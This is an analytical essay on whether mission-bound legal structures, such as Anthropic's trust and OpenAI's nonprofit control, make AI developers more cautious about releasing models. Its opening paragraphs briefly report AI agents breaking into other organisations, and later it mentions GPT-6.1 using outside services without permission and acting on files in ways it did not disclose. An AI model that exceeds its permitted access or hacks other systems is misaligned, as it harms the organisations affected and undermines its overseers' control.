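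The summer's agent incidents also affected both kinds of developer. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed a break-in by Muse on 5 August, and Google disclosed three break-ins by Gemini on 18 September.

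Neither founder beliefs nor legal form easily explains Meta's delay. Zuckerberg did not found the company out of fear of advanced AI, and Meta has no overseers who can overrule him. The Muse break-in may be a better explanation, because even a chief executive with no particular worry about catastrophe might postpone a product that had just hacked another company. However, it is unconfirmed whether Meta decided on the delay before or after the break-in.

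Customers might also have wanted OpenAI to hold GPT-6.1 back. A business that gives an agent access to its files needs to know what the agent did to them, and it doesn't want the agent using outside services without permission. The faults that Jain described would have made GPT-6.1 a worse product as well as a more dangerous one, so OpenAI might have shelved it for commercial reasons under any legal form.

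Commercial self-interest explains the Mythos decision less well. Most people Mythos could have harmed were not Anthropic's customers, and the abilities that made it dangerous also made it valuable to buyers. Anthropic still had its reputation to protect, and partners such as Amazon and Microsoft needed to repair their own software before attackers could use a similar model. But the decision is better evidence of caution beyond ordinary quality control than the shelving of GPT-6.1.

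Governments restricted some models directly. The US Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 within days of its June release, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* dates the order to 12 June and notes that it is hard for outsiders to tell an ordered suspension from a voluntary one. According to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*, OpenAI then limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request and released the model to the public on 9 July.

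The table excludes these two restrictions because the government initiated them, but they may have influenced decisions that it includes. After June, developers knew that the government might suspend a model it considered too dangerous, and that restricting one voluntarily could avoid a worse interruption. The day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1.

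Amodei would probably accept that motives can be mixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. He also claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi agreed only in part. He wrote that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into its choices in ways that are not obvious.

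Shared causes can also hide a real effect of structure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's leaders want to wait two weeks and its overseers would insist on six. Without outside pressure, the structure adds four weeks. If the threat of a government order makes every developer wait eight weeks, the structure adds nothing, because the overseers would have demanded only six. Similar behaviour across developers in 2026 would then be weak evidence of what the same overseers would do once the threat had passed.

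### How little so few developers can show

With so few developers, even a perfect pattern would be weak evidence. For example, three mission-bound developers might all have been cautious in 2026 while three conventional ones were not. If legal form had nothing to do with caution, any three of the six would be equally likely to be the cautious ones. There are 6! / (3! × 3!) = 20 ways to pick three developers out of six, and only one picks the three mission-bound ones, so the chance of this result is 1 in 20, or 5%. This is a one-sided exact test, which counts only results in which the mission-bound group is more cautious.

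The comparison covers only five developers, with Anthropic and OpenAI in the mission-bound group and Google, Meta and xAI in the other. There are ten ways to pick two developers out of five, so even if both mission-bound developers held back more than all the others, that result would have a 1 in 10 chance of arising by luck.

The actual split by legal form was far from perfect. If Google's restriction counts as caution, four of the five developers held something back, and xAI is the exception. The exception would be one of the three conventional developers 60% of the time by chance. If Google's restriction doesn't count, three of the five were cautious, and the probability that both mission-bound developers would be among them by chance is 30%. Either result would be unsurprising if legal form made no difference.

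Counting decisions instead of developers would make the sample look larger than it is, because Anthropic's two decisions came from the same leaders under the same trust.

The small sample also makes real effects easy to miss. Suppose mission-bound developers were cautious 80% of the time and conventional ones 40% of the time. With three of each, the result would reach the usual 5% threshold only if all the mission-bound developers were cautious and none of the conventional ones were. The probability of that is 0.8³ × 0.6³, or about 11%, so a study of this size would miss this large difference almost nine times out of ten.

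More developers would reduce the role of luck, but they would not by themselves separate the effect of legal form from that of belief. Suppose the mission-bound developers in the first example were also the only ones whose founders both feared AI and trusted overseers to restrain it. Sorting the six by founders' beliefs would produce the same two groups and the same 1 in 20. If beliefs and legal form matched this way among 300 developers on each side, the two groups would still be the same whichever way they were sorted. Separating the two effects requires developers with similar beliefs but different legal forms, or the reverse, such as one whose founders share the beliefs of Anthropic's founders but which has no trust, or one whose trust constrains leaders who never wanted it.

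### What the Future of Life Institute's index measures

The Future of Life Institute publishes the best-known comparison of AI developers on safety. Its latest edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and information sharing. A panel of seven experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its domain grades.

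| Developer | Overall grade | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |

The other four companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, all scored below 0.9. The two mission-bound developers ranked first and second, both overall and on governance. This could look like evidence that their structures work.

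The governance grades can't show whether mission-bound developers held back more, because they partly measure legal form. One of the four governance indicators is whether a company's legal set-up includes enforceable commitments to put safety before profit. The other three concern whistleblowing, meaning how staff can report dangers and what happens to those who do. A developer that adopted a trust and changed nothing else, including its release dates, could get a better grade. The panel also had no fixed weights for the four indicators, so nobody can subtract the part of the grade that comes from legal form.

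The overall scores have the same problem to a smaller degree. The order doesn't depend on governance, since the letter grades in the other five domains average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Google DeepMind. But those domains mostly cover tests, published policies, research and the behaviour of released models, and no indicator counts delayed or cancelled launches.

The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so of the six decisions in the earlier table, only the restriction of Mythos Preview came early enough to affect the grades. It had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful, which seriously limits the grades as a measure of conduct, particularly since the institute itself concluded that stated commitments were an unreliable guide to safety practice.

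Even at face value, the scores don't follow legal form closely. Google DeepMind, which asked Alphabet for more independence and didn't get it, finished 0.27 points behind OpenAI, a smaller gap than the 0.38 points by which OpenAI trailed Anthropic.

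## What happened when overseers and leaders disagreed

When overseers and leaders want the same thing, outsiders can't see what the overseers add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's trustees would insist on delaying a dangerous model by ten weeks. If Dario Amodei also wants ten weeks, the company waits ten with or without the trust. If he openly argues for two weeks and the company still waits ten, the trust has added eight. If the company waits only two, the trustees failed to get the longer delay they wanted. Open disagreement is the most direct test because it shows what the leaders would have done on their own, information that every comparison between developers lacks.

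Disagreements that become public are not typical. If both sides can tell who would win, the weaker one will usually give way in private to avoid a public defeat. A dispute is more likely to become public when one side has misjudged its own strength. Public disputes will therefore involve many overseers who overestimated their power, so counting how often overseers lose them makes overseers in general look weaker than they are.

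Fried and Reiter found only three companies whose overseers can override investors. Two of them, OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's, have had an open conflict.

### What OpenAI's board could do and what it knew

In November 2023, the directors of the OpenAI nonprofit controlled the whole company. They had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, as TIME noted, and investors couldn't remove them. The board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Any four of them could dismiss the chief executive.

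Whether directors would use this power depended on who sat on the board. Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit in which Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich insiders. In October 2025 testimony (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), Sutskever said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He had not thought it feasible until several directors left and most of those remaining were not "obviously friendly with Sam". His opportunity came from these departures rather than from a change in the board's legal powers.

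The directors also depended on Altman for information. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure relied on the company's leaders to keep the board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

Some of these doubts concerned releases. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). At the trial she added that this hadn't surprised her, because she was used to the board not being very informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). The board had no chance to object to what became OpenAI's most important launch, though nothing in Toner's account suggests that it would have. Another trial report, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, counts the deployment of GPT-4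 in India among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal.

The most serious allegation was about a safety review. OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board to examine new models. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go before this board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). In 2023 Sutskever had made a similar accusation about GPT-4 Turbo to the independent directors, but he had heard it from Murati. In his deposition he said he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

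Murati's testimony is first-hand evidence that Altman misdescribed a safety requirement, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI released the model without a review, as Musk's lawyer alleged. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, was assuming that allegation was true when he told the jury that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour as an expert witness.

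### The dismissal and Altman's return

The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the directors should dismiss Altman. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked her accounts with several of the people she mentioned. He later said it hadn't occurred to him to do so.

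On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman as directors. It said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, as Stokel-Walker recalls. Sutskever had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fried and Reiter. Microsoft, which was OpenAI's main investor, also pressed for Altman's return, as did several venture capitalists. The employees may have been loyal to Altman, but they also held shares in a company worth more than $80 billion that his dismissal seemed likely to ruin, so their threat doesn't show whether loyalty or money mattered more to them.

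The executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever disagreed, though he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would have been right. A director of an ordinary company would be unlikely to give Toner's answer, since her first duty would be to the shareholders, who were about to lose their investment.

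Sutskever recalled that the directors also considered a proposal that weekend for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, though he didn't know which side had suggested it. He opposed the idea and the other directors were much more supportive, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended quickly. If the talks had succeeded, OpenAI's board would have put Dario Amodei in charge of the company he had left three years earlier. Any caution that followed would have come from his beliefs, but he would have been in charge because of the nonprofit's power over the business. When overseers can choose the leader, it is hard to separate the effect of the leader's beliefs from that of the legal form.

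On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. In March 2024 Altman regained his seat, and OpenAI added three directors with experience running large organisations. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors did not seem to have "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

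### How far the dispute was about release safety

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the pace of development, the company's finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him.

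This looks like a flat denial that safety had anything to do with it, but there is reason to be cautious about it because OpenAI did not publish the full report, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), and the board that received the report had just expressed full confidence in Altman. But Sutskever, who had wanted Altman removed, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review.

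The former directors' accounts are closer to the review than the public argument about it suggests. Toner testified that the dismissal came from a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, not from any one action. McCauley spoke of lies, resistance to oversight, and complaints from senior executives. WilmerHale ruled out statements to investors, customers and business partners as a cause of the dismissal, but did not rule out statements to the board, which the directors had complained about.

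The accounts differ over what the lost trust had to do with safety. WilmerHale reported that no product's safety had caused the dismissal. McCauley said the directors doubted that they were exercising meaningful oversight at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Both accounts can be accurate, because safety was why Altman's honesty mattered so much to McCauley, but she worried less about any model OpenAI had released than about whether the board would hear the truth about later ones.

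A quarrel over Toner's position made the distrust worse. In October 2023 she had published the CSET paper that compared Anthropic's release of Claude favourably with ChatGPT's. Sutskever thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director and at one point supported removing her. According to the same trial report that mentions India, Altman then falsely told another director that McCauley wanted Toner out. If that is right, Altman was trying to change who oversaw him, and the directors had a reason to act unrelated to any model.

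The dismissal was a dispute about Altman's honesty with the board and his executives, including his alleged dishonesty about safety reviews. But Toner, McCauley and Sutskever have not described the board trying to delay or stop a particular model, so the crisis is not an example of overseers demanding caution about a release and losing.

### Failure, defeat or a different kind of test

Fried and Reiter treat the episode as a failure of the structure because the directors nearly wiped out the investors and may have left OpenAI less safe. Fried told Gioino that the directors had thought Altman could not be trusted to lead a safe OpenAI, yet he stayed while the directors and leading researchers who cared most about safety left.

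That is a fair description of the result, but the board may not have caused all of it. Sutskever testified that he resigned in 2024 because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. Researchers with valuable ideas often leave to start companies, and he might have done so without a boardroom crisis. We also don't know how OpenAI would have behaved if the directors had done nothing and Altman had kept telling them as little as before.

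Another view is that the structure worked and other people then overpowered the board. The directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman, and WilmerHale agreed that they were entitled to. Neither Altman nor the investors had the votes to reverse the decision. The directors gave in because the company would have been worth very little without its employees, and no charter can make employees stay. On this view, stronger legal powers would not have helped, but better preparation might have. WilmerHale found that the board had acted hastily, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Sutskever also thought the process was rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. O'Brien and Hadero reported Taylor as saying that the directors had acted in good faith but hadn't anticipated some of the instability.

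This view explains the events of November better than the idea that the structure simply failed. It also counts against the purest form of the selection explanation, in which a legal form merely expresses what the founders want. Altman had helped design the structure, and its directors used it to dismiss him against his wishes and those of the main investor. But the beliefs of individuals mattered too. The crisis began when Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, took his complaints to the independent directors. An ordinary board can also dismiss a chief executive who misleads it, but investors couldn't replace OpenAI's board, and it was willing, at least for a few days, to put their whole investment at risk.

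Altman's quick return is weak evidence that OpenAI's staff would have overturned a decision to halt a model release, mainly because the episode tested trust in a chief executive. Dismissing a popular leader threatens every employee's job and shares, whereas a three-month delay to a model only makes them wait. If the board had demanded a delay and explained the danger, some of the 700 might well have supported it.

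The 2023 dispute at OpenAI shows how a halt might never happen. Directors can't stop a launch they learn about on Twitter, and they are unlikely to object to a model if somebody has wrongly assured them that it needs no review. OpenAI's board had plenty of formal power but too little reliable information. It tried to fix this by replacing the chief executive, but it had too little support once it acted.

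### The Ben & Jerry's dispute

At Ben & Jerry's, overseers and leaders disagreed about a product. Unilever bought the ice cream maker from its shareholders in 2000 and agreed to give it a separate board, controlled by independent directors who would choose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission" and integrity, while Unilever kept control of operations and finance.

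In July 2021 the independent directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. They thought selling there was inconsistent with Ben & Jerry's social mission. In response, some people boycotted Unilever, and several American states sold their pension funds' holdings in it, worth almost $1 billion in total. According to Gioino, Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. That was far more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth, though the dispute probably did not cause the whole fall.

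The directors did not get what they wanted either. In 2022, before the old licence ran out, Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, in Israel and in the territories Israel controls. The sales the directors had tried to end never stopped, and the directors lost the chance to end them later. Unilever spun off its ice cream businesses in 2025.

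This case separates the influence of founders from the effect of legal structure better than any case at an AI developer. The founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, had given up control 21 years earlier, and Unilever's executives opposed the decision. The independent directors could still announce it because a legal agreement gave them that power. Overseers can therefore make a company do something its leaders reject. But the decision had no effect on sales, so by that measure the directors added no restraint.

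With a licence to sell ice cream, as with a model release, overseers may want to give up revenue to benefit people outside the company. Investors bear the cost, and nobody can measure the benefit well enough to say how much revenue is worth giving up. The directors also can't easily predict how customers and governments will respond.

Unlike the Ben & Jerry's directors, overseers at an AI developer could lose the argument and still add valuable restraint, provided that their decision took effect at once. A developer that holds back a model for two months before giving in still leaves others two months to repair their software. A boycott cancelled before it begins achieves almost nothing. The Ben & Jerry's directors announced theirs long before the licence expired, which gave Unilever time to undo it.

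The reasons for the decisions also differ. The directors took a position on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and Unilever's customers and several state governments strongly disagreed with them. A warning that a model can break into banks may persuade people who share none of the overseers' politics. Unilever could also get around the directors because it controlled the finances and could make a separate deal with the licensee. Anthropic and OpenAI have no parent company that could do this, although in 2023 OpenAI's employees and Microsoft had enough power to get around its board anyway.

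### No public dispute at Anthropic

No dispute between Anthropic's trustees and its leaders has become public. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, said in November 2023 that what had happened at OpenAI couldn't happen at Anthropic. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that a similar crisis was possible.

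If the trustees did clash with the founders, they would probably do so less visibly than OpenAI's board, because they can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. An unhappy trustee could also decline another one-year term instead of resigning in protest. At least three of the five original trustees have left, if the trust still has five seats. There is no sign that a disagreement drove any of them out, but a departure over a disagreement would look the same as a routine one.

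Outsiders have few other ways to find out because, as loops notes, the trust doesn't have to make public filings. Even though OpenAI's crisis was very public, little came out about the safety reviews until Musk sued. Sutskever testified about his memo nearly two years after he wrote it, and the jury heard Murati's testimony in May 2026. If Anthropic's trustees objected to a model this year, the public might not learn of it until 2029, if at all.

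The trustees may also lack an informant. OpenAI's independent directors acted after a co-founder and the chief technology officer brought them evidence against Altman, including a 52-page memo. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's seven founders have stayed united since they left OpenAI. This may mean that they have nothing to complain about, or that they settle their complaints among themselves. Either way, the trustees are less likely to receive such evidence.

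Ben & Jerry's shows that overseers and leaders can disagree without any public sign of it. According to Fried and Reiter, its directors and Unilever resolved their conflicts privately for about two decades. An observer in 2015 might have wrongly concluded that the directors were powerless or content.

Anthropic's three years without a public dispute aren't surprising either. Ben & Jerry's went about 21 years before its open conflict, and OpenAI went a little over four after it took on investors in 2019. That makes two conflicts in roughly 25 years, or about 8% a year. At that rate, Anthropic would have about a 78% chance (0.92³) of going three years without one. Two companies are too few for a reliable rate, and Anthropic's kill switch probably makes its trustees more careful, which would raise that chance further.

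Three years of silence does count against the idea that the trustees regularly fight the leaders in public. In this table, four descriptions of the trust start out equally likely, and the probability of each is then updated according to how well it predicts that silence. All the numbers are invented.

| What the trust is like (illustrative) | Probability beforehand | Chance of three quiet years | Probability afterwards |
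|---|---|---|---|
| Powerless | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| Powerful, but agrees with the leaders | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| Powerful, and settles disputes privately | 25% | 80% | 27% |
| Powerful, and clashes with leaders in public | 25% | 40% | 13% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two before it, divided by the sum of those products, 75%. For the powerless trust, that is 0.25 × 0.9 / 0.75, or 30%. The chance that the trust fights in public falls by almost half, while the other three descriptions remain nearly equally likely. Of those three, only the trust that settles disputes privately adds restraint, so the quiet years are weak evidence about whether Anthropic's trust adds any.

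The trust has also had its full powers for only part of this period. In late 2023 it could choose one of five directors, so the trustees could not have forced a dispute with the board. By October 2026, a few weeks before Anthropic went public, they could choose four of seven. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put increasing pressure on the structure, so the lack of disputes before it is a poor guide to what happens afterward.

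## What happened when the structure changed or the leaders left

Anthropic's trustees and founders have not yet disagreed in public, but a company's leaders or legal form can change without such a dispute. A change in caution may be due to the legal form if the form changed while the leaders stayed, or to the leaders' beliefs if they left while the form stayed the same. OpenAI has had several such changes since 2019, and Anthropic had a large one in November 2026, when it listed its shares.

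### What a before-and-after comparison can show

Comparing the same developer at different times removes some of the differences that distort comparisons between developers. Its founding history, its home country and most of its staff stay the same from one year to the next, so they can't explain why it became more or less cautious.

The weakness is that other things change at the same time. Let Y₁(0) be the number of weeks for which a developer delayed a model before it adopted a structure, and Y₂(1) the number of weeks for which it delays one afterwards, under the same leaders. Y₂(0) is the later delay if it had never adopted the structure, which nobody can observe. Then:

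Y₂(1) − Y₁(0) = ( Y₂(1) − Y₂(0) ) + ( Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) )

The first bracket on the right is the restraint the structure adds. The second is the change that would have happened anyway because models became more dangerous, rivals caught up or the developer's funding changed. All three have changed a great deal since 2019, so the second bracket could easily be larger.

Comparing a developer with a rival that kept its legal form can help estimate the second bracket. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's delays rise from two weeks to six after it adopts a trust, while a conventional rival's rise from two weeks to five. The trust then seems to have added only one of the developer's four extra weeks, since the rival's delays rose by three weeks without one. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if both developers' delays would have risen equally without the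 trust, which is doubtful if one of them has just built a much more dangerous model.

Companies tend to restructure when they need money, and people tend to resign when they dislike something the company is already doing. A company's caution may therefore have started to fall before the restructuring or resignation that seems to explain it.

### OpenAI's capped-profit company and the first departures

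OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, a month after announcing it would withhold the full version of GPT-2. The nonprofit kept control and most of the leaders stayed. Investors could earn only a fixed multiple of what they put in, and any profit above that would go to the nonprofit. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) quotes the subsidiary's operating agreement, which said the duty to the mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

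The change in legal form did not visibly affect how OpenAI released GPT-2. The company kept releasing the model in stages and published the full version only in November, eight months after opening itself to investors. This is a weak test of whether legal form matters, because GPT-2 earned nothing and investors had no reason to want it released sooner.

In June 2020 OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, as a product through an online service with a waiting list and did not publish the weights. This let OpenAI cut off customers who misused the model and also sell access. Investors and worried researchers could support the same policy for different reasons, so the policy doesn't show whether the new structure had made OpenAI less cautious.

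Dario Amodei and six colleagues then left OpenAI over disagreements about AI safety, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). The nonprofit still controlled OpenAI, so their departure comes closer to changing the leaders while keeping the structure fixed, although Altman remained in charge.

The selection explanation predicts that OpenAI would become less cautious without these people and that they would be cautious elsewhere. Both seem to have happened at first. OpenAI, which had a nonprofit parent, ended the waiting list for GPT-3 in November 2021 and opened ChatGPT to the public a year later. Meanwhile, the people who had left were at Anthropic, which had no trustees yet and was keeping its first Claude for research instead of releasing it.

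GPT-4 fits this account less well. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, and said it had spent six months of that time making the model safer. Some of the wait probably went into preparing a product, but it was still a long delay for a company that had supposedly lost its cautious people. The nonprofit's directors probably didn't cause the delay, since they hadn't heard about ChatGPT before its release.

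ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out less than four months apart, under the same chief executive and legal form. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT as a research preview, and it ran on a less capable model than GPT-4. The releases probably differed more because of how dangerous OpenAI thought each model was than because of the company's legal form or the people who had left.

### The departures of 2024

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, left in May 2024. Mira Murati followed in September. OpenAI still had the same legal form, with a nonprofit parent, but most of the directors who had dismissed Altman in 2023 had gone.

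Press reports give a rough measure of how OpenAI's testing changed. *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (Washington Post, 2024) reported that the company had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, April 2025) reported that some staff and outside testers were getting days for work that had once taken months.

OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. This is plausible, since a computer can do in an afternoon what once took a team weeks. GPT-4o was also a smaller advance over its predecessor than GPT-4 had been, so it may have needed less testing. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into the tests, and testers who have only a few days could miss abilities like these.

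OpenAI's safety tests had begun to get shorter before the departures. GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024, a day before Sutskever announced that he was leaving. Leike complained about OpenAI's priorities when he resigned, so hurried testing may have contributed to the departures. The departures may then have made later tests shorter still, but the reports are too rough to separate that effect from the decline already under way.

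OpenAI also loosened its written safety policy in April 2025, allowing itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The nonprofit still had full control at the time. Its directors did not prevent the revision, and it is unconfirmed whether they questioned it.

### The nonprofit control that OpenAI's leaders tried to end

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. According to the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit would have exchanged its control and other assets for shares and run separate charitable projects. OpenAI's leaders said they needed the change to attract more investment.

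A group of AI researchers, legal scholars and former employees wrote an open letter, *Not for Private Gain*, asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in. They argued that OpenAI's plan to reorganise was illegal and would remove safeguards from the nonprofit. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it decided this after talking to civic leaders and both attorneys general. It completed the reorganisation in October with the nonprofit still in control.

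By 2025 OpenAI's leaders had tried to end nonprofit control, so the fact that it remained in place was no longer good evidence of what they wanted. Their attempt is the best evidence in OpenAI's history for separating the effect of founder beliefs from that of legal form.

In the earlier invented example, 40 cautious founders and 5 others adopted a structure. Suppose 10% of the cautious adopters and 60% of the others later try to get rid of it. Those who try to leave would be 4 cautious founders and 3 others, so 57% of them would be cautious, compared with 89% of all adopters and 50% of all founders. If a law forces these seven to keep the structure, a comparison between them and developers without one will be much less affected by selection.

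OpenAI's leaders may have tried to end nonprofit control for reasons that had little to do with safety. Altman could have wanted more money for computing power and still intended to test every model carefully. The attempt therefore shows only that OpenAI kept nonprofit control for reasons other than its leaders' enthusiasm for it, not that Altman would have been reckless without the nonprofit.

The nonprofit's board had been prepared to give up control but changed course after outsiders objected. Charity law, rather than the board, preserved the structure, because it gave two state officials a say that no shareholder could buy out. A founder who had chosen an ordinary company in 2015 would not have faced this obstacle in 2025. This supports the structural explanation in a way that the behaviour of trustees and directors does not, because the legal form that worried founders chose kept restricting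 the company after its leaders wanted something else.

The leaders still got much of what they wanted. The reorganisation removed the limit on investors' profits, one of the safeguards critics had wanted to keep. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, told Frazier the May announcement had "little impact" on his concerns. He feared the new company would no longer have a legally enforceable duty to put the public's interest above profit. The attorneys general later partly addressed this concern by requiring directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security.

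The new arrangement also gives the OpenAI Foundation shares in the business, which were worth about $130 billion in October 2025. If delaying a launch reduced OpenAI's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose $6.5 billion that it could have spent on charity. Its directors could therefore sincerely believe that launching on time does more good than waiting, a temptation that Anthropic's trust does not face.

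In 2025, the end of OpenAI's profit cap benefited investors, but the attorneys general also wrote stricter safety rules. OpenAI became visibly more cautious in 2026, when it restricted GPT-6 Astra and shelved GPT-6.1, but by then its models had also become far more capable and its agents had broken into other people's systems. There is no public evidence that the Foundation changed either decision, so this caution cannot be credited to the 2025 settlement.

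Fried thinks OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to relax the settlement. Fried told Fortune that Altman seems "quite effective at getting what he wants", though Altman did not get everything he wanted in 2025. If he tries again and the officials refuse, OpenAI will have kept the structure against its leaders' wishes twice, which will further weaken the selection objection.

### Anthropic's rewritten safety policy

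Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's own rules for testing and protecting its models. From 2023 it included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. Anthropic dropped that pledge in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

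The company dropped its pledge while the same seven founders ran it and the trust was still in place. Since neither its leadership nor its legal form had recently changed, something else must have, and the most obvious candidate is competition. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made its own requirements depend on its rivals' conduct. The two developers had different leaders and legal forms but loosened their policies in a similar way, as one would expect if both were responding to the same pressure.

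Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, explained the change in Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). He said that stopping would not have helped anyone and that it made little sense to bind Anthropic alone while competitors raced ahead. If the most careful developer pauses and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful developer loses the advanced models it needs for safety research.

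The founders made a similar argument in 2023, when they wrote that too much caution would leave careful researchers studying outdated systems. The rewrite may therefore reflect the same beliefs in a tougher market. Their public statements also fit a less generous reading, that their worry weakened as the company grew and they found a respectable reason to drop an expensive promise.

Critics can reply that Anthropic wrote the pledge for exactly this situation. A promise that lapses without a significant lead applies mainly when nobody is close behind and pausing is easiest. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, raised a different concern, telling Time that without firm thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

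Anthropic could revise its previous policy only with the board's approval, and the board had to consult the trust first. It is unconfirmed what advice the trustees gave, or whether any director voted against the rewrite. But the trust did not prevent it, and the trustees have not publicly objected. They may have found Kaplan's argument convincing. If so, overseers who share the founders' view of competition will do little to restrain them when competition is the reason for taking a risk.

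Anthropic's weaker pledge did not necessarily make it less cautious. By Amodei's account, the company began holding back Mythos in the same month that the new policy took effect, and in the autumn it postponed its next large training run, though no rule required it to. thezvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow the pace of development on its own, apart from letting outside evaluators in. The postponement is at least a partial exception, though a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause would be.

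Before the February rewrite, Anthropic executives who wanted to continue without adequate safeguards would have had to break a published pledge or persuade the board to change it. Now they have to judge how far ahead the company is and how large the danger is, and wishful thinking could easily distort both judgements. While the founders are in charge, Anthropic's caution therefore depends more on their beliefs than it did before, and their successors will have the same discretion.

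### The stock market listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, and they began trading at $111.50. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, of which the company expected to receive about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times.

The listing also changed the structure while the leaders stayed. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the seven drafts of the prospectus that Anthropic published. The first draft left control with the trust, and a later one added a special share for the founders. So the founders obtained control just before they let in public investors, rather than through the trust's original design.

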